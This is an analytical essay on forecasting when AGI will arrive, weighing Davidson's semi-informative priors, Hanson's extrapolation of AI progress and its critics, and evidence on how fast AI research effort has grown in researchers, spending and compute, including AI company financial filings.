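Davidson starts the count with a project that spent $1 on compute in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by a factor of a hundred billion, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million training the language model GPT-3. Together these changes amount to nearly eighteen tenfold increases in compute over 64 years. By 2036 Davidson expects the price to fall another hundredfold, with the largest training run costing either $100 million or $100 billion. That would add 3.3 or 6.3 more tenfold increases.

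The same ceiling applies here. With the lower spending, the years after 2020 account for 3.3 of 21 tenfold increases, so the estimate can't exceed 16%, however high the first-trial probability is. With the higher spending, the limit is 26%. The lower limit is below the 20% that applies to researchers because, with the lower spending, compute grows more slowly after 2020 than it did before. Rapid growth in compute since 1956 is therefore not enough to explain a central estimate of 15%.

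Much of the difference comes from the start date. Davidson averages four ways of turning growth in compute into a probability, and two of them start late enough to leave out most of the failures since 1956.

| How the probability is set | $100 million run by 2036 | $100 billion run by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of compute relative to research | 7% | 13% |
| Compute of a human lifetime | 8.9% | 16% |
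| Compute of evolution, with a late start | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread from a late start up to evolution | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

The first method converts the researcher-year estimate using the number of doublings of compute that are equivalent to one doubling of total research. Davidson puts this number at about five, based on an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total research had roughly doubled in that time. The estimates in the first row would be 13% and 22% if the number were one, and 4.4% and 8.1% if it were ten.

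The other methods are based on biology. Under the second, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, about 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3 used about a third of that, so this method implies a nearly 50% chance of AGI by 2020. AGI had not arrived by then, which counts heavily against the method.

Under the third method, AGI is impossible until developers can afford to run a brain-sized system for two weeks to test it, which takes about 10²¹ FLOP. The chance of AGI reaches 50% by 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is twenty tenfold increases above that starting point and is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. GPT-3 had completed only about 2.5 of those increases, so there are few failures to count against AGI. With 3.3 more increases by 2036, the chance is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. This is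 higher than the second method's probability for 2036, even though the third method sets a far higher bar for an even chance.

The fourth method does not use trials. It assigns a 20% probability to AGI needing more compute than evolution used and spreads the other 80% evenly over the twenty tenfold increases in compute, or 4% each. Ruling out the increases already completed raises that to about 4.5% each, so 3.3 more tenfold increases give a 15% chance of AGI.

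Giving equal weight to the four methods and the two spending levels produces the central estimate of 15%, with a preferred range of 2% to 25%. The first method alone, counting from 1956, gives about 10%, and Davidson attributes most of the difference to the late start. Whether 15% is reasonable therefore depends largely on whether decades of research on much weaker computers should count as failed attempts. There is a good case that they shouldn't if the research lacked only compute. But this is a claim about how AGI will be built, so the forecast no longer rests on analogy alone. Sarma and colleagues add that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and that forecasters assume rather than demonstrate that matching it would produce AGI.

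The spending assumptions are also out of date. Compute has grown faster since 2020 than forecasters expected at the time, according to a 2025 check described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. This faster growth favors the right-hand column.

### Replacing economic growth with compute

MTAIR's simpler model has a compute version too, meant for people who think that better hardware is the main cause of better algorithms. It replaces years with doublings of compute, so the chance of success in the next doubling is

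P = 1/(C + n)

Here C is the number of doublings so far without success, and n depends on how many doublings a forecaster would have expected to need at the start. Choosing n is difficult because, for ambitious science projects, the forecaster has to decide how many years of ordinary research are equivalent to one doubling of compute, and the historical record doesn't show this.

MTAIR normally measures the wait for transformative events in doublings of the world economy, but its compute version uses doublings of compute instead. There is an argument for switching units partway through. The main input was arguably people for the Agricultural Revolution and the size of the economy for the Industrial Revolution. Gross domestic product (GDP) is a fair measure of both, because before farming the economy grew only as fast as the population. If the main input to AGI is compute, a count based on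 GDP may badly understate how fast that input is growing.

The argument is reasonable, but counting a faster-growing input adds past failures as well as future chances of success, unless the input's growth has recently sped up or the forecaster has a reason to start the count late. MTAIR's illustrative figures imply a wait of about seven economic doublings between transformations. On Davidson's figures, the compute of the largest project doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020. A forecaster who treated one doubling of compute as equal to one doubling of the economy would have expected AGI decades ago, and would now have to explain why more than fifty further doublings did not produce it.

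### The combined estimate

Davidson's central forecast combines all three counts. It gives 30% of the initial weight each to calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. Davidson then adjusts these weights according to how well each view predicted the absence of AGI by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the calendar-year count gave AGI an 18% chance of arriving by then, and the researcher-year count gave it a 35% chance. Because the researcher-year count predicted less well, it loses about a fifth of its weight relative to the calendar-year count.

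The result is a probability of about 8% for AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Davidson's low estimate for 2036 is 1%, based on a first-trial probability of 1/1000, 7% growth in research, no weight on compute and a 20% initial chance that AGI is impossible. The high estimate is 18%, based on a first-trial probability of 1/100, 16% growth, a $100 billion training run and mostly late start dates. Davidson regards both estimates as fairly extreme because each requires several inputs to shift the probability in the same direction.

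The weights are a matter of judgment. Putting all the weight on calendar years would halve the central estimate, while putting it all on compute would nearly double it. The explainer *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* ranks the reference classes and the increases from counting researchers and compute as the most important parts of the framework.

Davidson also calculated the combined estimate assuming no AGI by 2025, for readers in 2021 who thought the technology of the time ruled out AGI by then. This lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive by 2025, so the model's current estimate, even accounting for growing effort, is close to what the calendar-year count gave in 2020.

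The case for counting effort depends on how the first-trial probability was chosen. Davidson tried to choose one that did not already assume unusually fast growth in effort, and advises anyone who based theirs on fields where effort grew unusually fast to give more weight to the calendar-year count.

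## Do the analogies and trends already include rising effort?

Often they do. Governments and companies also put more people and money into past technologies once those technologies looked feasible or valuable, so the time each one took already reflects rising effort. A forecaster who starts from those times and then adjusts for rising effort in AI counts the same growth twice. Trends within AI carry a similar risk, because researchers observed them while compute was growing roughly a thousandfold every twenty years.

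### Effort behind past technologies

Nuclear weapons took fifteen years, from 1930 to 1945, making them one of the quickest successes on Davidson's list. Nearly all the money came in the last few years. President Franklin Roosevelt tentatively approved a bomb in January 1942, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The original plan was to spend about $148 million by 1944, but spending reached $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times as much. The project built plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium because nobody was sure which would be practical to produce.

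Congress agreed to fund the Apollo program in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. Spending on Apollo peaked at $3.0 billion in fiscal year 1966, about 15% of the program's total cost, and astronauts landed on the Moon three years later. At the height of the effort, NASA had more than 34,000 employees and 375,000 contractors, according to *Budget of NASA*.

Federal energy research also surged, but it produced less. Funding rose sharply after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, and from 1975 to 1980 the government spent about as much per year on energy research as it had on Apollo. Funding dwindled in the 1980s, when oil became cheaper. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one clear goal, while the energy program had several that sometimes conflicted.

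| Program | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Average per year | Share of GDP in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1975–80 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.1% |

Crash programs are extreme cases, but budgets were growing across American science. Federal research funding rose twentyfold from 1940 to 1964, according to Gruber and Johnson (quoted in *US Federal R&D spending decline*). That is about 13% a year, slightly more than the 11% Davidson assumes for the number of AI researchers. The comparison is rough, since budgets also pay for equipment and higher salaries. Still, it is hard to argue that research effort on the technologies of that period was constant.

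### Only unusual growth justifies a correction

As in the researcher-year count, the result depends on how fast AI effort grows relative to effort in the comparison class. Davidson shows that, under steady growth, if AI effort grows twice as fast as effort in the class, the chance of AGI in the first N years of research equals the chance that the calendar-year model gives for the first 2N years.

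The correction can even lower the forecast. Suppose the fields behind Davidson's first-trial probability had grown 13% a year, instead of the 4.3% Davidson uses as typical. AI's 11% growth would then be slightly slower than theirs, and the central forecast for 2036 would fall from 4.2% to about 3.7%.

As Davidson says, the typical growth rate should ideally come from the same projects that informed the first-trial probability. That would be difficult, because the eleven successes on the list took a median of 75 years and some go back to the eighteenth century. The size of the correction for researchers is therefore uncertain.

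One way to avoid double counting is to measure each project from the start of heavy funding. The fifteen years for nuclear weapons include about twelve quiet years before that point, and the bomb took three and a half years after it. The Moon landing took eight. Someone who thinks AI has reached the same stage could reasonably compare its surge with those surges, and would then expect AGI much sooner than the full project histories suggest.

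I would not put much weight on two examples, though, especially when people remember them because they succeeded. The energy program shows that a surge can also end without comparable success. And governments may have been willing to pay for a bomb because physicists already had a fairly good idea of how to build one. In that case, the short wait reflects the state of the science as well as the money.

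The case for correcting the analogies is stronger for growth in compute than for growth in the number of researchers. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Hanson notes that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and asks what other widely useful product had improved remotely as fast. That is an improvement of about 41% a year. Steam engine makers had no input like that, so their record can't already include its effect. But AI researchers have had it for most of the field's history, so counting it also gives more weight to their failures so far.

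### Hanson's estimate from past progress

Some forecasters extrapolate from AI's own record instead of comparing it with other technologies. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson, a former AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA, guessed that AI had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, at least in the areas that deal with probability. A few other AI veterans at a conference he attended gave similar answers, and none of them had noticed any acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

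Over the next five years, Hanson asked more researchers the same question about their own subfields. The replies, listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, range from under 0.5% for explanations that people can understand to 20% for natural language processing, with most between 5% and 10%. Two people said that constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding solutions that meet a set of conditions, had already reached human level twenty years earlier.

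AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) converts the answers into a median wait of 372 years from 2020 for human-level AI. Take an answer of 5% given in 2012. If twenty years covered 5% of the distance, the full distance would take 400 years at the same rate. Twenty of those years had passed by 2012 and another eight by 2020, which leaves 372.

One advantage of this method is that researchers have seen the last twenty years of their subfield, whereas they would have to predict the next twenty. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) notes that people tend to be too optimistic when asked directly when a project will finish, and a question about past progress may avoid that. Hanson also asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years before, which kept researchers from defining it as only the areas that happened to do well.

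### What 372 more years would involve

In 2021 Mark Xu published a reply based on interviews with Carl Shulman. Their point was that the twenty years in Hanson's question were not twenty years of constant effort. Compute for AI research grew about a thousandfold in that time, so extending the trend means assuming that compute keeps growing at a similar rate:

1. If the world economy grows 3.5% a year for 372 years, and spending on the largest training run grows with it, that spending rises by a factor of more than 10⁵.
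2. If the price of compute falls tenfold every 7.7 years, each dollar buys about 10⁴⁸ times as much.
3. Together, these make the largest training run about 10⁵³ times bigger.
4. GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP, so the largest run at the end of the period would use about 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

Over twenty years, the same growth rates multiply compute by about 800, close to the thousandfold growth the argument starts from. This estimate leaves out the recent jump in the share of the economy spent on AI, which would raise the total.

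Hanson's extrapolation therefore implies that AI developers will need about 10⁷⁶ FLOP, which is 10³⁵ times the 10⁴¹ FLOP estimated for evolution. Ordinary computers couldn't perform that many operations even with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. Xu and Shulman know that growth would stop long before then, and they argue that a method with this implication must be flawed, since evolution needed far less computation.

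One objection is that evolution might have been very lucky. We could only ask the question if intelligence had evolved, however unlikely that was, so our existence doesn't show that 10⁴¹ FLOP is usually enough. Xu and Shulman doubt that this selection effect hides much extra difficulty, citing the timing of the main steps in evolution and cases in which similar abilities evolved independently. Luck would also have to account for a factor of 10³⁵, which seems unlikely.

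### Linear and logarithmic progress

Xu and Shulman use compound interest to explain the mistake. Suppose you invest $1 at 10% a year and want $10 billion, which takes about 241 years. After 217 years you have $1 billion, or 10% of the goal, and the other $9 billion takes only 24 more years. If you assumed that 10% of the money meant 10% of the time, you would expect the whole thing to take about 2,170 years, which is nine times too long.

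The alternative is to measure progress by the logarithm of your wealth, so that each tenfold increase counts equally. Going from $1 to $10 billion takes ten such increases. You are 10% of the way there when you have $10, after 24 years, and multiplying those 24 years by ten gives the right total time.

We don't know which kind of measure Hanson's respondents had in mind. Grace suggests that some may have thought of progress as steady exponential growth and not called that "acceleration". If so, a low percentage could still mean a short wait. For example, a subfield that went from 0.5% to 5% of human-level ability in twenty years has covered less than 5% of the distance. If it keeps growing tenfold every twenty years, it reaches 50% after another twenty years and 100% about six years after that.

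Suppose instead that the answers were logarithmic, with each thousandfold increase in compute covering 5% of the distance. Extending them in a straight line would then be correct, but covering the whole distance would take sixty tenfold increases in compute, which implies absurdly large training runs. So a forecaster can't defend the 400-year estimate just by saying that 5% was meant logarithmically.

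Xu and Shulman conclude that progress will seem to researchers to speed up as inputs grow, with much of the visible progress coming in the last few tenfold increases. They give the example of chimpanzees, whose brains are more than a tenth the size of ours. Most people would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90% of the way to human level. Yet more than 99% of evolution's time had passed before chimpanzees appeared.

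This is a good reason not to extend the percentages in a straight line, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive. The investor can calculate a date from the interest rate and the target. For AI, we know roughly how fast compute has grown, but not how much AGI would require, and using a logarithmic scale doesn't reveal that amount.

### Is compute the right thing to count?

The obvious reply to Xu and Shulman is that something other than compute may be holding AI back. If researchers wouldn't know how to build AGI even with unlimited compute, then 10⁷⁶ FLOP is just the amount that would happen to be available by the time they worked out the ideas, not the amount AGI requires.

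Hanson is badly placed to give this answer, having argued that hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms. Hanson's evidence is that the two have improved at similar rates. Over fifteen years, for instance, computers became 43 million times faster at solving one production-planning problem, with processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Records for chess programs and physics simulations also show roughly half the improvement coming from each. Hanson explains this by arguing that ideas for better algorithms are always plentiful, but researchers can only try many of them once the hardware is good enough.

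If that is right, compute is the main input to count, and the objection about 10⁷⁶ FLOP applies in full. Hanson's view also implies that algorithms should improve more slowly when hardware does, so a forecaster who accepts it should expect a slowdown in chip progress to hold AI back by more than the direct effect of slower hardware.

The hardware explanation probably applies to only some advances. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes methods that help mainly at large scale from those that also help small models. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a stable range, sped up the training of small networks in 2016 and is still used in much larger ones. Researchers could have benefited from it without waiting for today's computers.

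The 372-year estimate is still implausible if effort is measured in researchers instead of compute. If the number of AI researchers, 22,400 in 2019, grew 11% a year for 372 years, it would exceed 10²¹. Even at the 4.3% growth typical of US research, it would reach about 140 billion, many times the world's population.

These numbers show that the growth can't continue, but they don't show that AGI will come sooner. Evolution gives us some idea of how much computation would be enough for AGI. We have nothing similar for the number of researchers, so someone who thinks researchers are the main constraint could conclude that progress will slow and AGI will take longer than 372 years. Xu and Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger for those who think compute is the main constraint.

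Hanson also doesn't always treat the estimate as a fixed number of calendar years. Writing about a future economy that doubles every month, Hanson converted three centuries of AI progress into about twenty doublings of the economy and said that ten doublings would then take ten months. This avoids the mistake of treating time as the input, but it still assumes that AI has a very long way to go. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records the same general view, that AI is probably at least a century away and unlikely to arrive without much warning.

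### The 2016 survey

A larger survey gave much shorter estimates. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability that area had covered in that time. AI Impacts extended the answers in a straight line, as it had with Hanson's.

| Group | Responses | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 years |
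| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| At least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| Answering about machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 years |
| Answering about a narrower subfield | 70 | 44 years |

The median for everyone matches the answer to the survey's direct question, in which the median researcher gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2056. Other ways of asking about the date gave less consistent results, so the two answers don't necessarily confirm each other.

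Hanson suggested that the surveys differed because everyone in his informal sample had at least twenty years of experience in their field. That seems to explain part of the difference. Restricting the 2016 survey to people with that much experience raises the median to 142 years, though with only eight responses. The choice of subfields may also matter, because Hanson's sample included areas outside machine learning, such as knowledge representation.

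Experienced researchers may give longer estimates because they are averaging over slower decades. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress was accelerating. So did four of the nine people who answered that question in Hanson's sample, and three of those four placed the acceleration within the previous five years. Researchers new to the field in 2016 had seen only the fast period. Which group forecasts better depends on whether future progress resembles that period.

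Xu and Shulman's argument also applies to these results. Over 142 years, their growth rates lead to about 10⁴³ FLOP, still about a hundred times the estimate for evolution. Over 36 years, they lead to only about 10²⁸ FLOP, which is no reason to reject the 36-year estimate. But in the years before and just after the survey, compute for the largest deep learning models was growing about tenfold a year, mainly because companies were spending more. Another 36 years at that pace would multiply it by 10³⁶. If the newcomers' fast progress depended on such growth, extrapolating it in a straight line could be too optimistic, unless progress speeds up near human level as Xu and Shulman expect.

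### What a trend assumes about effort

Extrapolating a trend measured while inputs grew exponentially generally assumes that they will keep growing at the same rate. If that rate changes, the forecast may need to move earlier or later. In an illustrative scenario from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 because compute grows more slowly.

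## Does economic success raise research effort, and how fast has effort grown?

AI companies are spending far more on research than most forecasters expected a few years ago, and compute accounts for most of the growth. Anthropic spent about five times as much on research compute in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. The number of researchers has almost certainly grown more slowly, though good counts are hard to find. It is less clear how much of the growth comes from economic success, because compute was already growing quickly when AI companies had very little to sell.

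### Why a larger market attracts research

An improvement is worth more to a company that can sell it to more customers, so a growing market makes research more profitable. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), work this out for drug companies competing to own the best medicine of a given type. Any firm can enter the competition, and firms keep entering until another dollar of research earns back only a dollar. Yearly research spending then settles at

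R = π − r/δ

Here π is the yearly profit from owning the best drug, r is the interest rate, and δ is the average number of innovations per dollar of research. Suppose the best drug earns $10 billion a year, the interest rate is 10%, and each billion dollars of research produces an average of 0.05 innovations. Firms will spend 10 − 0.1/0.05, or $8 billion a year. If the profit doubles to $20 billion, they will spend $18 billion. If it falls below $2 billion, they will do no research.

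The model is hard to test because large markets encourage new products and good products also create large markets. Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the aging of the baby boom generation, which changed the number of potential customers for each type of drug for reasons unrelated to science. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs of that type rose by about 4%. Actual sales also seem to have risen by about 4%, so innovation grew roughly in proportion to sales.

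Later estimates are lower. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) found that a 1% larger expected market led to only 0.23% more innovation. If AI revenue grew tenfold, a proportional response would produce ten times as much innovation, but the lower estimate implies only 1.7 times as much. These studies count new drugs, not the research behind them, so a weak response could mean that firms did little extra research or that the extra research produced few new drugs.

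Basic research may not respond to market size at all. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins studied the decade after the US government began covering prescription drugs for older people under Medicare Part D, and found no causal effect of the larger market on biomedical research. If AGI still depends on scientific ideas that no company can sell, customers' money may do little to speed up their discovery.

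### Who pays for AI research

Until recently, the money for AI research came mostly from investors. OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was only about $28 million, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at about $105 billion a year, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. This total slightly overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI.

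Customers have quickly taken over from investors in paying for Anthropic's compute. According to its accounts, revenue covered only half of its compute bill in the first half of 2025 but was nearly twice the bill a year later. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus it published before selling shares. Some investors have a further reason to fund its growth, because they are also its suppliers. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

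Competition also pushes spending up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research. A company that believes this has reason to keep investing in research even when its current products sell well.

MTAIR's budget assumptions include both company and government races. The budget for an AGI project starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project of 2021, follows the recent trend for some years, and then normally grows only as fast as the world economy. If companies race, it rises until it reaches the same share of world GDP as technology firms' research budgets. If a government runs the project, it rises to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year for the United States. MTAIR compares this to the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but each of those peaked at about 0.4% of GDP.

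Other forecasters also expected spending to follow success. Davidson thought a $100 billion training run was plausible only if earlier investments had paid off, in which case the prospect of huge returns from AGI might attract very large sums. In Cotra's biological anchors model, the incentive to build a transformative system drives up spending on the largest training run until it reaches 1% of GDP. So at least two of the best-known forecasts already accounted for the economic argument, though they could still be wrong about how fast spending would grow.

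### Counting people

Davidson's figure of 11% annual growth in AI researchers comes from counts of published papers. These counts leave out research that companies don't publish, and they can rise because each researcher publishes more. Company headcounts avoid both problems, but they include lawyers and salespeople.

Those headcounts have grown very quickly. Anthropic began 2023 with 85 employees and OpenAI had 375 that February, according to The Information. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so its headcount tripled each year on average. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 during 2026, which would mean slightly more than doubling each year. Google DeepMind, an older laboratory, had about 6,700 employees in 2025 and was growing by 40%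 a year, according to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*.

It would be a mistake to read these as growth rates for the whole field. A researcher who leaves a university for Anthropic adds one person to Anthropic's headcount and nobody to AI research. A rough calculation suggests how much difference the three companies could make:

1. If the field had grown 11% a year from the 22,400 researchers who published AI work in 2019, it would have about 46,500 in 2026.
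2. The three companies have about 20,000 employees between them, using OpenAI's target for 2026.
3. Suppose that half of those employees are researchers, and that all of them came from outside the field and are missing from the paper counts. The field then has 56,500 researchers.
4. That is growth of 14% a year since 2019.

In Davidson's researcher-year model, raising the annual growth rate from 11% to 14% increases the chance of AGI by 2036 by only about one percentage point. The growth estimate leaves out many other companies, including all the Chinese ones, so the true rate could be higher. If the field had grown 30% a year, it would now have about 140,000 researchers, about 94,000 more than at 11%. The headcounts can't rule out growth that fast, but they are far from showing it.

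### Counting money

Anthropic's prospectus gives unusually good data on research spending because it lets outsiders separate research compute from the cost of serving customers. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |
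| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Training, research and internal use (minimum estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

Research compute grew very fast, but much more slowly than revenue. If the whole increase were a response to revenue, each 1% of revenue growth would have added about 0.6% to research compute, which is between the two estimates for drugs. This comparison is rough because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute in 2026 depended partly on the sales it expected when it placed the orders.

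The last row of the table also includes Anthropic staff's use of Claude, some of which is unrelated to research. It leaves out researchers' pay, which Epoch AI could not separate from the company's other expenses.

Total compute spending has kept rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. These totals include the cost of serving customers.

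The largest spending figures in the news are a poor measure of research effort. The hyperscalers, the companies that own the biggest data centers, will make nearly $700 billion of AI-related capital investments in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some of that pays for leases and power contracts for future capacity. Epoch AI points out that most AI compute probably isn't going to the leading laboratories. OpenAI's compute budget is about 7% of the hyperscalers' total, and part of it goes to answering ChatGPT users' questions. Comparing a budget for renting compute with the cost of building it is imprecise, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

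Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion on compute over several years, but it has not yet received most of that compute.

### Counting compute

Growth in spending understates growth in compute because each dollar buys more compute every year. Chip counts can also understate it. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of the TPU chips it makes for Google rose by about 65%, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

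*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, while the amount of compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Together, these account for the compute used in the largest training runs growing about fourfold a year.

The largest training run is only part of the research effort, because companies also use compute for experiments, including many that fail. Outsiders rarely see how much. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates OpenAI's total compute for training and experiments from 2018 to 2025, using its nonprofit's tax returns and Epoch AI's data. This total grew roughly exponentially, at about the same rate as the length of task that AI systems could complete. That length doubled every seven months, which implies that research compute grew about 3.3-fold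 a year. Converting spending into compute required guesses about which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how much of the time they were busy. The estimates also don't separate experiments from final training runs.

Google DeepMind's computing power is even harder to estimate, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between research and everything else. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip).

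The growth rate in these series seems to have changed little. Training compute was already growing quickly in the 2010s, when AI laboratories had almost no revenue. Davidson notes that spending on the largest runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. That is more than threefold a year, faster than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware investment over the past decade. Commercial success seems to have allowed growth to continue once the sums became enormous, rather than made it faster. A forecast that extends the recent trend in compute therefore already includes much of the effect of AI's economic value.

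The leading companies' spending may be an exception, since it has grown three- or fourfold a year, faster than the long-run trend for hardware. But they have achieved this growth partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, which can't continue indefinitely.

### How the forecasts of effort turned out

The clearest comparison is the cost of the largest training run, which several forecasters predicted. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The tournament's 169 participants included 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests), but only about 30 of them answered the questions on compute.

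Training runs have no public price list, so the last row of the table starts from GPT-3's $4.6 million cost in 2020 and multiplies it by 2.5 each year.

| Source | Cost of the largest run | Growth after that |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | $35 million by 2024 | Doubles every 8.4 years |
| Cotra | $1 billion by 2025 | Doubles every 2.5 years |
| Davidson's long-run projection | $1 billion by 2036 | None |
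| Trend from GPT-3 | $180 million in 2024, $450 million in 2025, $1.1 billion in 2026 | Doubles every 9 months |

Cotra's figure for 2025 was about twice what this trend gives, and the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was a fifth of what it gives. The trend reaches Davidson's cost for 2036 in 2026, ten years early. It is only an extrapolation, but Anthropic's accounts make it plausible, because a $1 billion training run would have used about a sixth of the company's research compute in the first half of 2026.

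The superforecasters' longer-term forecast did worse. Their doubling time implies a largest run costing about $300 million in 2050, a level the trend passed in 2025. Their forecast for 2024 was already too low in 2023, a year after they made it. Hadshar explains that many participants estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what companies would be willing to pay for a transformative system. Reasoning from economic incentives gave the better forecast in this case, though Cotra's growth rate after 2025 now looks too slow for the near term.

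Errors of this size can change a forecast by decades. Putting the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model moves its median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. The assumed growth in spending causes more of that change than any other input Hadshar compared. Both sets of forecasts also underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy.

Fourfold yearly growth since 2020 is about twice the average pace between 1956 and 2020. It amounts to about 3.6 tenfold increases in compute, more than the 3.3 that Davidson's lower spending case allowed for the whole period to 2036. An acceleration like this should raise the estimate from Davidson's model, but the model now counts the increases so far as failures because they have not produced AGI.

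Davidson's first method for compute, which counts from 1956 and treats five doublings of compute as equal to one doubling of total research, shows how the two effects balance:

1. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to adding about 27.4 tenfold increases to the denominator.
2. By the end of 2026, compute has gone through about 17.9 + 3.6 = 21.5 tenfold increases without AGI.
3. Another ten years of fourfold growth would add about 6.0 more.
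4. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 6.0/(27.4 + 21.5 + 6.0), or 11%.

Davidson's 2020 estimate by the same method was about 10%, so the estimate has barely changed even though compute grew much faster than the lower spending case assumed. The 11% figure is generous because it assumes ten more years of this growth, which would lead to a training run costing about $10 trillion. If the largest run reaches only $100 billion by 2036, compute grows by about 3.7 orders of magnitude instead of 6.0, and the estimate falls to about 7%. A late start date would give higher estimates.

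### When success draws effort away from research

A company's headcount is not a reliable measure of its research, because a successful company may hire mostly for sales, customer support and building products around customers' needs. Sales and related work is the largest category of job openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's plan to nearly double its staff was part of a push to sell to businesses. Job openings are only a rough guide to hiring, since one advertisement may lead to several hires or none.

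Companies can also move chips from research to products. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers, earned $16.3 billion in revenue, and had more demand than it could serve. It would presumably have earned a lot more by moving chips from research to customers, but it did the opposite, and the share of its compute that served customers fell from 44% to at most 27%. The worry that products will crowd out research is therefore reasonable for staff, but Anthropic's figures are evidence against it for compute. Shareholders who want profits sooner could still push the company to move compute away from research.

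Secrecy may also waste effort, because companies that don't publish their results may repeat each other's experiments, including the failures. Their combined budgets would then overstate how much distinct research they do. But a forecast based on percentage growth depends less on the share of work that is duplicated than on whether that share is increasing. If half of all experiments were repeats in 2020 and half are today, useful effort has grown as fast as total effort. Useful effort would have grown more slowly if companies have become more secretive as the stakes have risen, which seems likely but is hard to measure.

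Newcomers may also contribute less than the people already there. Acemoglu and Linn similarly note that the extra drugs a larger market attracts may be less useful than the rest. Davidson wanted a growth rate for AI researchers that accounted for their quality, but found none in the available sources. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, so at least 63% of its staff had been there for less than a year. Many of them will have needed help from colleagues who could otherwise have been doing research. Adding chips takes much less of existing staff's time, though someone still has to think of experiments worth running on them.

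## How much progress does extra research effort buy?

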